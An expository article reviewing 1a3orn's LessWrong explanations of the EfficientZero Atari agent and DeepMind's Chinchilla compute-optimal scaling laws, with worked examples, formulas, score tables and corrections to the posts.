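# 1a3orn's explanations of EfficientZero and the Chinchilla scaling laws

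## The two posts and the ideas they build on

1a3orn is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of writing about artificial intelligence. Two of 1a3orn's posts explain machine-learning papers to people who have not read them. *EfficientZero: How It Works* (2021) covers EfficientZero, an agent that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play per game. *New Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2022) covers a paper in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing, and trained a model named Chinchilla to test the answer. 1a3orn drew forecasts from both papers, and enough time has passed to check them.

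The EfficientZero post came out in late 2021, within weeks of the paper, and another LessWrong post had linked to it by 4 December. 1a3orn wrote it as a long tutorial for "someone who can program, or is at least broadly technically literate", who knows the basics of supervised learning (training a network on examples with known answers) but has not kept up with reinforcement learning. 1a3orn warned that anyone with no exposure to the subject should expect to reread parts of it. By the end, the reader should know how the agent works, how it improves on its predecessors and which further improvements were likely over the next 3 to 24 months. Where 1a3orn did not understand why a technique worked, the post says so.

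The Chinchilla post is much shorter, at roughly a thousand words, and closer to a news report. DeepMind published its paper on 29 March 2022, and the following week *Is the scaling race finally on*, a LessWrong post, referred readers to 1a3orn for the details. 1a3orn named no target reader this time, and planned to cover the old rules for sizing a model, the new rules, why nobody had found them earlier, and a few implications.

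1a3orn wrote about reinforcement learning again in *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, which LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* page dates to 24 January 2023. Later posts covered AI risk and regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of very short stories about rules that backfire, and *Propaganda or Science* disputes the evidence that openly released language models increase the risk of bioterrorism.

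### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A very small video game can illustrate all the terms that 1a3orn's tutorial relies on. The game has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and the player starts in cell 2. On each turn the player steps left or right. Cell 1 holds a coin worth 1 point, cell 5 holds a chest worth 10, and reaching either one ends the game.

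The agent is the program that plays, and the game is its environment. After every action, the environment returns an observation (here, a picture of the corridor) and a reward (here 0, except on the last turn). One play from start to finish is an episode. In the corridor, a single picture contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. In real Atari games, one frame may not be enough. A frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Programmers therefore often stack the last few frames (1a3orn gives 4 to 10) into a state, meaning a description with all the information relevant to acting.

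The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from the present turn $t$ to the end of the episode at turn $T$:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T$$

From cell 2, stepping left earns 1 point immediately, while stepping right earns nothing for two turns and then 10 points on the third. An agent that compared only the next reward would always step left.

A policy is whatever makes the agent's decisions. It usually gives a probability for each available action, so an untrained agent might have a 50% chance of moving left and a 50% chance of moving right in every cell. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. In the corridor, always moving right is optimal.

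Two further functions measure how good a situation is. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing, except that the agent's first action is fixed as $a$ and it follows $\pi$ only afterwards. For the coin-flipping policy these come from three small equations. Cell 2, for instance, is worth half of 1 point plus half of whatever cell 3 is worth. The solution is:

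| Cell | State value | Action value of left | Action value of right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 5.5 | 10 |

These numbers depend on the coin-flipping policy as well as the cells. For an agent that always goes right, cell 2 is worth 10. 1a3orn makes the same point with a chess example. If the world champion Magnus Carlsen started a game against 1a3orn eight points' worth of pieces behind, the position would still have a high value for Carlsen.

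The table also shows how an agent can improve on a bad policy. Right has a higher value than left in every row, so an agent that has only chosen actions by coin flip, but has recorded the results, can play perfectly by switching to the higher-valued action. In a bigger game, the agent has to repeat the process, estimating the values of its new policy and then switching again. This loop is called policy iteration.

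Now suppose the agent has only the column of state values. It has the value 5.5 for cell 3, but no information that pressing "right" leads there. It lacks a model, which is a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. With a model, the agent can work out that left earns 1 point and ends the game, while right earns no points but leads to a cell worth 5.5. Agents that use a model are called model-based, and those that don't, such as agents that learn the action values directly, are called model-free.

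An agent with a model can compare several imagined futures before it acts, but good models are hard to build. The naive approach is to train the model to predict the next observation, and most of what it then learns is useless for planning. 1a3orn's example is a self-driving car whose model uses its capacity to predict clouds, waving branches and a marital argument in the car in front. DeepMind introduced MuZero, the direct predecessor of EfficientZero, in 2019. MuZero learns its own model of a game and plans with it, but avoids this problem.

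1a3orn treats return and policy, which are part of the problem statement, as more basic than the value functions. The value functions are tools that many current algorithms use, but some approaches, such as evolutionary methods, skip them.

### What the tutorial leaves out

1a3orn cut material from the EfficientZero post "aggressively and in some cases silently". One announced cut was discounting, which most agents use to give later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying a reward by 0.9 for each turn of delay. 1a3orn left it out because it cluttered the formulas and added no insight specific to EfficientZero, but called this "a pretty sketchy decision".

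Leaving out discounting is probably the right choice for a tutorial, but it means that an agent can pick the action with the highest optimal action value, which 1a3orn says amounts to playing optimally, and still never reach the chest. If the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and follows the optimal policy after its next move, going right is worth 10. Going left is also worth 10, since the agent can turn round and walk to the chest afterwards. An agent that broke this tie the wrong way would pace between cells 2 and 3 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, going right is worth 9 and going left only 7.29, so there is no tie.

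Most of the planning method is missing too. MuZero and EfficientZero both plan with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which expands the most promising imagined sequences of actions first. 1a3orn describes what the search takes in and what it produces, then skips nearly everything in between, on the grounds that it hardly changes from one agent to the other and that the essay was "already way too long". Major parts of MuZero that EfficientZero does not modify are gone as well. The only version of MuZero in the tutorial is MuZero Reanalyse, the much more sample-efficient variant on which EfficientZero builds. (Sample efficiency is how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.)

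A reader can follow the case for each of EfficientZero's three main changes but could not rebuild the agent from the post alone. 1a3orn mentions some smaller changes to the search and the networks only in parentheses, relying on the judgement of the agent's designers that these changes matter little.

### Atari 100k and the human-normalized score

EfficientZero is known for its results on Atari 100k, a benchmark researchers use to compare sample efficiency. The agent starts with randomly initialised networks and gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. A step usually holds one action for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second, so 100,000 steps come to about an hour and fifty minutes of play. The selection favours games where it is fairly easy to make some progress. It excludes Montezuma's Revenge, for example, where even the first reward is hard to reach.

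Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In the corridor, random play averages 3.25 points. Suppose the human reference player averages 8.25 because they sometimes settle for the coin. An agent that averages 7.25 then scores (7.25 − 3.25) / (8.25 − 3.25) = 4/5, or 80%. Without subtracting the random average, random play would score 39%. A perfect agent scores 135% here, but in games with no natural maximum, the score can reach many times the human level.

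Those extreme games are the reason to look at the median across games as well as the mean. If an agent scores 50%, 80% and 1,000% in three games, its mean is 377% and its median is 80%. 1a3orn gives EfficientZero's result as "116% of human median performance". This is the median of the agent's 26 scores, not a comparison with the median human, as the wording might suggest. The agent therefore beat the human reference in at least half of the games, but may have lost in many of the others. The conference version of the EfficientZero paper, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), reports a slightly lower median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%.

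A score of 100% matches human players who, by 1a3orn's account, had also had about two hours with each game, so the comparison is with people who have just learned the game, not with experts. 1a3orn therefore says that the agent seems to exceed humans in sample efficiency specifically, at least on these games. 1a3orn also points out that the humans had a head start, because they had years of experience of the physical world and often of other video games.

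### The arithmetic of a training budget

Atari 100k limits an agent to two hours of play but doesn't limit computation, so the agent can train on those two hours as many times as its designers choose. The Chinchilla paper addresses the opposite situation, in which computation is scarce and there is, for now, as much text as anyone wants.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or part of one. The size of a training set is its number of tokens. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts to reduce the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Researchers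 average this over a large amount of text.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training run uses. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple approximation works well:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

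1a3orn doesn't write this formula down in the Chinchilla post but uses its main consequence. Training a model with 1 million parameters on ten books takes about as much computing as training one with 10 million parameters on a single book. By the same reasoning, the computing used to train GPT-3 could also have trained a model a tenth of the size on ten times the text (17.5 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens), or one ten times the size on a tenth of the text.

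These runs use the same amount of compute but end at different losses. If the model is too small, it lacks the capacity to make use of all that text. If it is too large, the budget runs out before it has been trained on enough text to set its parameters well. The split with the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal, lies in between. Finding it by trial and error at full scale is unrealistic. 1a3orn imagines a team about to spend 10 million dollars on a run a hundred times bigger than its toy version. Such a team would want more than intuition to guide its choice.

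A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and then extend to large ones. Kaplan, Child, Gray and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, found that loss follows a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In such a power law, each tenfold increase in one quantity cuts the loss by the same fraction, as long as the other quantities aren't limiting the model. The OpenAI team used these fits to calculate how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data, and recommended very large models. Other laboratories followed this advice until 2022, when DeepMind's researchers redid the measurements and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

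## How EfficientZero learns a game in two hours

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, so in *EfficientZero* 1a3orn explains MuZero first and then the modifications. MuZero is one of a series of game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Programmers had to give both programs the rules of the game so that they could work out which position each move would lead to. That is easy for Go but impractical for most other problems. MuZero starts without the rules and learns from play what its actions lead to.

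### MuZero's three networks

MuZero consists of three neural networks that train together as one.

The representation network turns the last few frames into a state $s_t$, a block of numbers (2,304 of them in EfficientZero). The dynamics network takes a state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and a predicted next state. MuZero can feed that predicted state back into the dynamics network, so it can look several moves ahead without playing them in the game. The prediction network takes any state, whether computed from real frames or predicted by the dynamics network, and outputs a policy and a value.

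In the five-cell corridor, the representation network would encode a picture of the player in cell 3 as a state. Given that state and the action "right", a well-trained dynamics network would output a reward of 0 and a new state that stands for cell 4. A second "right" would give a reward of 10.

MuZero's state only has to contain the information needed to predict rewards, values and policies accurately. Training never requires it to describe the picture, so MuZero avoids using capacity on irrelevant details such as clouds and waving branches.

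### What the search adds

The networks' outputs can contradict each other. In 1a3orn's example, the policy is split evenly between left and right, while the dynamics network predicts a reward of 1,000 for left and −1,000 for right. Monte Carlo tree search removes such contradictions. EfficientZero runs 50 simulations for each decision. A simulation follows a path of imagined states until it reaches a new one, takes the prediction network's value for that state, and uses it to update the averages for every action along the path. At each state on the way, it picks the action with the highest

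$$Q(s,a) + 1.25 \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return the search has found for the action, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions in that state. (The full formula in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* also has a logarithm, but with 50 simulations it adds less than 0.003 to the 1.25.) The second term favours actions that the policy rates as probable and the search has rarely tried, and $Q$ matters more as the counts grow.

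The search produces a visit count for each move. If the policy in cell 3 is 50/50 and the search tries left 8 times and right 42 times, the counts give a new policy of 16% left and 84% right. MuZero uses this policy to choose its move and as the target when it trains the prediction network. Halfway through training, EfficientZero starts squaring the counts before converting them to percentages, which would raise the 84% to 96.5%.

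1a3orn says that the search makes the outputs more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the dynamics network wrongly placed the chest on the left, the search would strongly favor going left, and only training on real rewards would correct the error.

1a3orn also writes that the search involves "no randomness", so that "Monte Carlo" is a misnomer. This is partly right, because MuZero, unlike older versions, doesn't evaluate positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. But during training, EfficientZero mixes random noise into the policy at the starting state of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search also tries moves the policy gives a low probability.

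A reader also objected to 1a3orn's claim that optimal play means picking the action with the highest optimal value, since some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, require a randomised strategy. 1a3orn agreed. But a single player with all the relevant information always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, even if the game itself is random, so the error doesn't affect the explanation of Atari.

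### Training on stored play

MuZero stores the games it plays. To train, it picks a moment from a stored game, encodes the frames, and runs the dynamics network forward along the actions the agent actually took. It then adjusts all three networks to reduce

$$E(r_t, u_t) + \lambda_1 E(p_t, \pi_t) + \lambda_2 E(v_t, z_t)$$

Each $E$ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The target for the predicted reward $r_t$ is the real reward $u_t$, the target for the network's policy $p_t$ is the search's policy $\pi_t$, and the target for the predicted value $v_t$ is $z_t$. In EfficientZero, the weight $\lambda_1$ is 1 and the weight $\lambda_2$ is 0.25.

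The value target needs some construction. MuZero could wait for the end of the episode and add up all the rewards, but learning that way is slow. It takes a short chain of $k$ real rewards instead and adds its own current estimate for the state at the end of the chain, a method called bootstrapping:

$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the one that 1a3orn left out. EfficientZero uses $k = 5$ and a $\gamma$ of about 0.988 per step.

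The Reanalyse version of MuZero reruns the search on stored games with its newest networks. A clumsy game from the first few minutes can then supply an up-to-date policy target, because the search finds what the agent should have done. EfficientZero recomputes 99% of its policy targets this way. DeepMind trained MuZero on 20 billion frames per game without re-analysis and on 200 million with it. This difference came up when the AI researchers Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero in late 2021. Ankesh Anand, a machine-learning researcher who commented on the post, urged 1a3orn to stress how much re-analysis matters for data efficiency, and 1a3orn added a paragraph about it.

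### "MuZero plus SPR"

All of MuZero's targets depend on reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it has come across different rewards in different situations. Two hours of play leaves little time for that.

EfficientZero's largest change is to add a training target that doesn't depend on reward. The target is taken, with small alterations, from Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), a 2021 method by Max Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues that trains an agent to predict its later internal states from its current one. 1a3orn therefore sums up EfficientZero as "MuZero plus SPR". SPR held the previous record on Atari 100k, with a median of 41.5%.

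The new target works as follows. After each action in a stored game there is a real next frame, which the representation network encodes as $s_{t+1}$. The dynamics network has meanwhile predicted a next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from the previous one. The two ought to match, so EfficientZero adds a self-supervised consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}} = -\cos\big(\text{sg}(P_1(s_{t+1})),\; P_2(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1}))\big)$$

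$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks that start with random values, and the cosine is 1 when its two inputs point in the same direction. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the encoded real frame as fixed and adjusts only the predicted side. If both sides could move freely, encoding every frame identically would be an easy way to a perfect match. EfficientZero applies this loss to each of five imagined steps and gives it a weight of 2, twice that of the reward loss. (At this point the post names MuZero as the agent that adds the target, a slip that a reader caught.)

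1a3orn calls the three-word summary lossy, and it does omit an important difference between SPR and EfficientZero. SPR is model-free, so its predictions help shape its representation during training but play no part in choosing actions. EfficientZero makes its predictions with the same dynamics network it uses for search, so better predictions also improve its planning. The summary also leaves out two of the three changes, although Anand thought one of them, the off-policy correction, hardly counted as separate because he read it as running Reanalyse twice. He preferred "MuZero ReAnalyse + SPR".

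### Predicting how much, but not exactly when

The next change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps, instead of trying to predict the exact step on which each reward arrives, as MuZero does. 1a3orn illustrates this with a knife falling towards your hand in the dark. You move because you expect pain within the next second or so, without needing to know exactly when.

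In the search, the value of an action is the sum of the predicted rewards along an imagined path plus the value of the state at its end:

$$Q(s_t,a) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

MuZero predicts each reward separately from a single imagined state, and imagined states get blurrier with every step. In Pong, if the paddle stays still while the ball approaches, the player will certainly lose the point, but it is hard to tell from a blurred state whether the ball has already gone past. EfficientZero instead passes the whole sequence of imagined states to an LSTM, a type of network with memory, which outputs the running total of the rewards, called the value prefix.

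The post's account of this is a little too simple. The LSTM trains on the correct total after every step, and the totals after steps 3 and 4 together determine the reward at step 4, so it still has to learn when rewards arrive. But the penalty for getting the timing slightly wrong is smaller. If a point is scored at step 4 but the network predicts it at step 3, MuZero has two wrong rewards, while EfficientZero has only one wrong total, at step 3.

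The designers tested this on a fixed set of 100,000 steps from a half-trained Pong agent. Predicting separate rewards gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on data held back from training. The network predicting separate rewards had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. This result supports their explanation, though only in one game.

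### Correcting for old play

The five real rewards in a value target come from whatever the agent did at the time. If it was still a beginner, the target measures how well a beginner would do over those five steps. With only two hours of data, EfficientZero has to reuse a lot of beginner's play. Its remedy is to shorten the chain as the data ages:

$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} u_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l \nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$$

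The length $l$ starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent played the game, to a minimum of 1. In the revised version of the paper, the agent collects data over 100,000 training steps and then trains for another 20,000, so $l$ rarely drops below 2.

A longer corridor shows the effect. It has ten cells, with the 10-point chest in cell 10, and the discount is 0.9. The current agent always goes right, so cell 4, six moves from the chest, is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. We assume the agent's value estimates are accurate and compare a recent game with one from 90,000 training steps ago. In both games, the agent passes through cell 4 and earns no reward in the next five moves.

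| Stored moves from cell 4 | Moves used | Cell reached | Its value | Target for cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent: right, right, right, right, right | 5 | 9 | 10 | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 |
| Old, uncorrected: right, right, left, left, left | 5 | 3 | 5.31 | 0.9⁵ × 5.31 = 3.14 |
| Old, corrected: right, right | 2 | 6 | 7.29 | 0.9² × 7.29 = 5.90 |

Without the correction, the agent would learn from the old game that cell 4 is worth about half its real value. The correction works perfectly here only because the first two moves happened to be good. If the old agent had gone left first, even a one-move chain would have given 4.78, because the target always includes the first stored move.

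1a3orn explains the shorter chain well but leaves out the other half of the correction. EfficientZero calculates the last term, $\nu^{\text{MCTS}}$, by running a fresh tree search from the final state of the chain with its current networks and taking the average value the search finds, instead of using the value network's estimate directly. This matters more when the chain is short, because the last term then has more weight in the target (0.81 after two moves, compared with 0.59 after five). If the value network estimated the value of cell 6 at only 5, using that estimate would give a corrected target of 4.05, whereas a search from cell 6 that found the chest and returned 7 would give 5.67.

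The omission matters less than it might seem. The designers removed each half separately in eight games, and in five of them, removing the variable chain length hurt the score more than removing the fresh search. In Up N Down, the score fell from 10,238 to 4,772 without the variable length, but only to 9,926 without the search. In Pong and Seaquest, removing the search hurt more.

1a3orn was more confident about the reason for this change than about the other two. The direct evidence shows a modest benefit. In Up N Down, the designers compared value targets from games played early in training with the returns the finished agent would get, and the correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569. For the newest games, the error was 0.441 even without the correction, so old data accounts for only part of it.

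### The scores

1a3orn's median of 116% comes from the first version of *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same figure. In December 2021, the designers posted a revision with three training runs per game, which gives a lower median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%.

The median dropped because of two games, not a general decline. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th best scores, and in both versions these belong to Pong and Q\*bert. Q\*bert fell from 115% to 102% of the human reference and Pong from 117% to 116%. The revision has two different averages for Q\*bert, and with the one from its table of separate runs, the median would be about 111.5%.

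The agent beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games. In seven of the other 12, it scored under 15% on a scale where random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%. In Private Eye it averaged 97 points, against 69,571 for the human.

The mean has a different weakness in that one very high score can raise it substantially. In Breakout, the agent scored 414 points and the human 30.5, which gives a normalized score of 1,432%. Without that game, the mean falls from 194% to 145%. The table includes this adjusted mean for each version of the agent, and for MuZero and SPR.

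| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean without Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientZero, first version | 116.0% | 190.4% | 142% |
| EfficientZero, revised | 109.0% | 194.3% | 145% |
| Without consistency loss | 34.0% | 88.1% | 59% |
| Without value prefix | 55.2% | 148.2% | 102% |
| Without off-policy correction | 83.6% | 147.5% | 98% |
| MuZero | 22.7% | 56.2% | 52% |
| SPR | 41.5% | 70.4% | 71% |

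The three rows that each leave out one change are identical in both versions of the paper, even though the designers cut the full agent's training from 220,000 steps in the first version to 120,000 in the second. Those rows probably belong with the first version, so its 116.0%, which 1a3orn used, is the fairer baseline.

1a3orn writes that the off-policy correction "does less than the other two", and gives the median score without it as 0.86, though the figure in the paper is 0.836. The ranking is right by median score, but removing the off-policy correction lowers the mean score as much as removing the value prefix does. The consistency loss is the most important change on every measure.

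The pattern also varies by game. In Crazy Climber, the agent scored higher without the value prefix (106,090) than with it (83,940). In Freeway, it scored 21.8 whichever change the designers removed.

### Why does the consistency loss help?

1a3orn could not explain why the most important change, the consistency loss, works. MuZero's strength was that it didn't have to predict irrelevant details. The consistency loss makes the network predict its own future states after they have passed through a network that starts out random, and nothing guarantees that the resulting states contain only relevant information. The loss could therefore plausibly have wasted capacity and made the agent worse. 1a3orn saw no way to have known in advance whether it would help.

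Julian Schrittwieser, the first author of the MuZero paper, replied that whether an extra target helps depends mostly on the amount of data. With so little play, the network has far more adjustable numbers than the data can pin down, so it easily overfits. An extra target limits how it can overfit, which is called regularization. With the usual 200 million frames, he expected the benefit to be much smaller and possibly negative. Another commenter called this an ordinary bias-variance tradeoff, in which extra targets help when data is scarce and are neutral or harmful in the long run. 1a3orn said this made sense.

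I find this the best available answer to 1a3orn's question, because it says when each of the two stories should hold.

The designers did not test removing the loss when training on 200 million frames, which would settle whether it improves final performance when data is plentiful. They write that the loss still speeds up training considerably with plenty of data, but they give no figures, and final performance may be no better even if training is faster.

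The designers' own explanation concerns the dynamics network. They trained one agent with the consistency loss and one without, froze both, and trained a decoder to turn their states back into pictures. The decoder worked for both agents on states that came straight from real frames. On states that the dynamics network had predicted, it recovered the basic picture only for the agent trained with the loss.

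This bears on 1a3orn's worry in two ways. Even the agent trained without the loss kept enough detail to redraw the current frame, so capacity was probably not very tight. The loss also clearly made the imagined states resemble real ones, which should help a search that consists entirely of imagined states. But the loss trains for that resemblance, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. A failed reconstruction also doesn't prove the information was missing, since the predicted states may have held it in a form the decoder couldn't read.

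EfficientZero also shifts its training images by a few pixels and varies their brightness, a common way to reduce overfitting. Another of the designers' tests rules out the simpler explanation that these alterations, rather than the consistency loss, account for the gains. In eight games, removing the alterations had mixed results, with scores improving in Asterix and Up N Down, while removing the consistency loss lowered the score in all eight.

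1a3orn also predicted that switching EfficientZero to a contrastive loss would give an immediate if modest gain. Contrastive learning pulls matching states together, as SPR does, but also pushes non-matching ones apart. Two days after the EfficientZero paper, DeepMind had published a comparison in which contrastive learning beat a method almost identical to SPR. Anand replied that the SPR team had already tried it on Atari and reported the results in an appendix to their paper, and he didn't expect it to help. He suspected that it did better in DeepMind's tests because those used Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, where the non-matching examples are more varied and so more informative. 1a3orn had missed the appendix, and added a note to the post withdrawing the prediction.

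## How the Chinchilla paper changed the rule for sizing language models

1a3orn boils OpenAI's 2020 advice down to two numbers. A laboratory with 10 times the compute should make its model about 5 times bigger and train it on about 2 times the data. These are rounded versions of the power laws that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted to their training runs:

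$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to model size times data. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, replaced this with an even split:

$$N \propto C^{0.5}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.5}$$

Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the compute calls for a model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much data (1a3orn writes 3.1). The model sizes given by the old and new rules diverge quickly as compute grows. Suppose a laboratory's budget grows after it has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which is close to DeepMind's optimum for that much compute.

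| Compute | OpenAI's rule | Tokens per parameter | DeepMind's rule | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 20 | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 20 |
| 100× | 29 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens | 2.4 | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 20 |
| 10,000× | 832 billion parameters, 240 billion tokens | 0.3 | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 20 |

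For a 100-fold increase in compute under OpenAI's rule, 1a3orn multiplies the rounded numbers and gets a model 25 times as large, trained on 4 times as much data. The exact law gives 29 times the size and 3.5 times the data.

Some laboratories built models even larger than OpenAI's rule prescribed for their compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, so it used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and slightly less text. With that compute, scaling up from GPT-3 by OpenAI's rule would have given about 364 billion parameters and 393 billion tokens.

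OpenAI's researchers knew that their rule could not hold forever. Another of their fits implied that, to limit overfitting, data should grow with compute as $C^{0.54}$. That exponent is twice the one in the rule and close to DeepMind's later figure. The researchers estimated that their laws would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and so must break down by then. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind published in 2021, used about 5.8 × 10²³, which is within that range. 1a3orn calls the old laws "now-falsified" and doesn't mention this warning.

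### Nine budgets and a line through the minima

DeepMind's team estimated the optimum in three ways, and 1a3orn presents the second because it is the easiest to follow. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget it trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on as much text as the budget allowed.

Plotting the final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, with the compute-optimal size at the bottom. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine curves' lowest points. This gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data. Extending the power law to Gopher's budget, almost 200 times the largest budget in the experiment, gave a model of 63 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

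The first method uses the loss throughout each training run, not just at the end. The team trained each model size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave 0.50 for both exponents and a best model size of 67 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

The third method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

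The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of limited training. The optimal split follows from a little calculus. Call the two exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the two numerators $A$ and $B$, replace $D$ by $C/6N$, and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero:

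$$N^{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, model size and data grow at the same rate. DeepMind's fit gave growth exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. At Gopher's compute budget, it gave a best size of only 40 billion parameters. The team attributed this lower figure to a slight bend in the relation between compute and loss.

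### Chinchilla against Gopher

All of these runs were far smaller than Gopher, so DeepMind tested the prediction at full scale. It trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times the parameters and 300 billion tokens. The 6ND formula gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) = 5.88 \times 10^{23}$$

operations for Chinchilla and

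$$6 \times (280 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) = 5.04 \times 10^{23}$$

for Gopher. By this count, Chinchilla had 17% more compute. DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher are 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³, so 1a3orn's "same compute" is fair to within the accuracy of the counting.

1a3orn skips the graphs of Chinchilla's test results and sums up the results as "Hey, number goes up!" On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

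This test was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training and a slightly different mix of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes alone clearly lowered the loss. DeepMind also ran a cleaner comparison, which 1a3orn leaves out. It trained two models with the same batch size and learning rate, using 10²¹ operations for each. One had 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size given by DeepMind's rule, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the size given by OpenAI's. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

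OpenAI's rule, applied as DeepMind did in the small comparison, would have made Gopher even larger, with about 485 billion parameters for the same compute budget. Chinchilla's win is therefore strong evidence against OpenAI's rule. It is much weaker evidence about whether the right exponent is 0.50 or, say, 0.55, because one pair of models at one budget can't show how fast the best model size grows with compute.

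### Why OpenAI's law came out differently

1a3orn attributes OpenAI's error to the learning rate, which sets how much each piece of training data changes the parameters. Programmers usually lower it during a run. 1a3orn writes that OpenAI used the same schedule for runs of all lengths, which distorted the results.

1a3orn's explanation follows DeepMind's. OpenAI's schedule lowered the learning rate over about 131 billion tokens. After 5 billion tokens, the rate has hardly come down, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there, and short runs look worse than they should. If this effect is strongest at small budgets, it makes small models with long training look best there, and the best model size then seems to grow faster with the budget than it should.

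Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25% too long noticeably raises the final loss. They did not show that it changes the best split between model size and data, which two groups tested in 2024.

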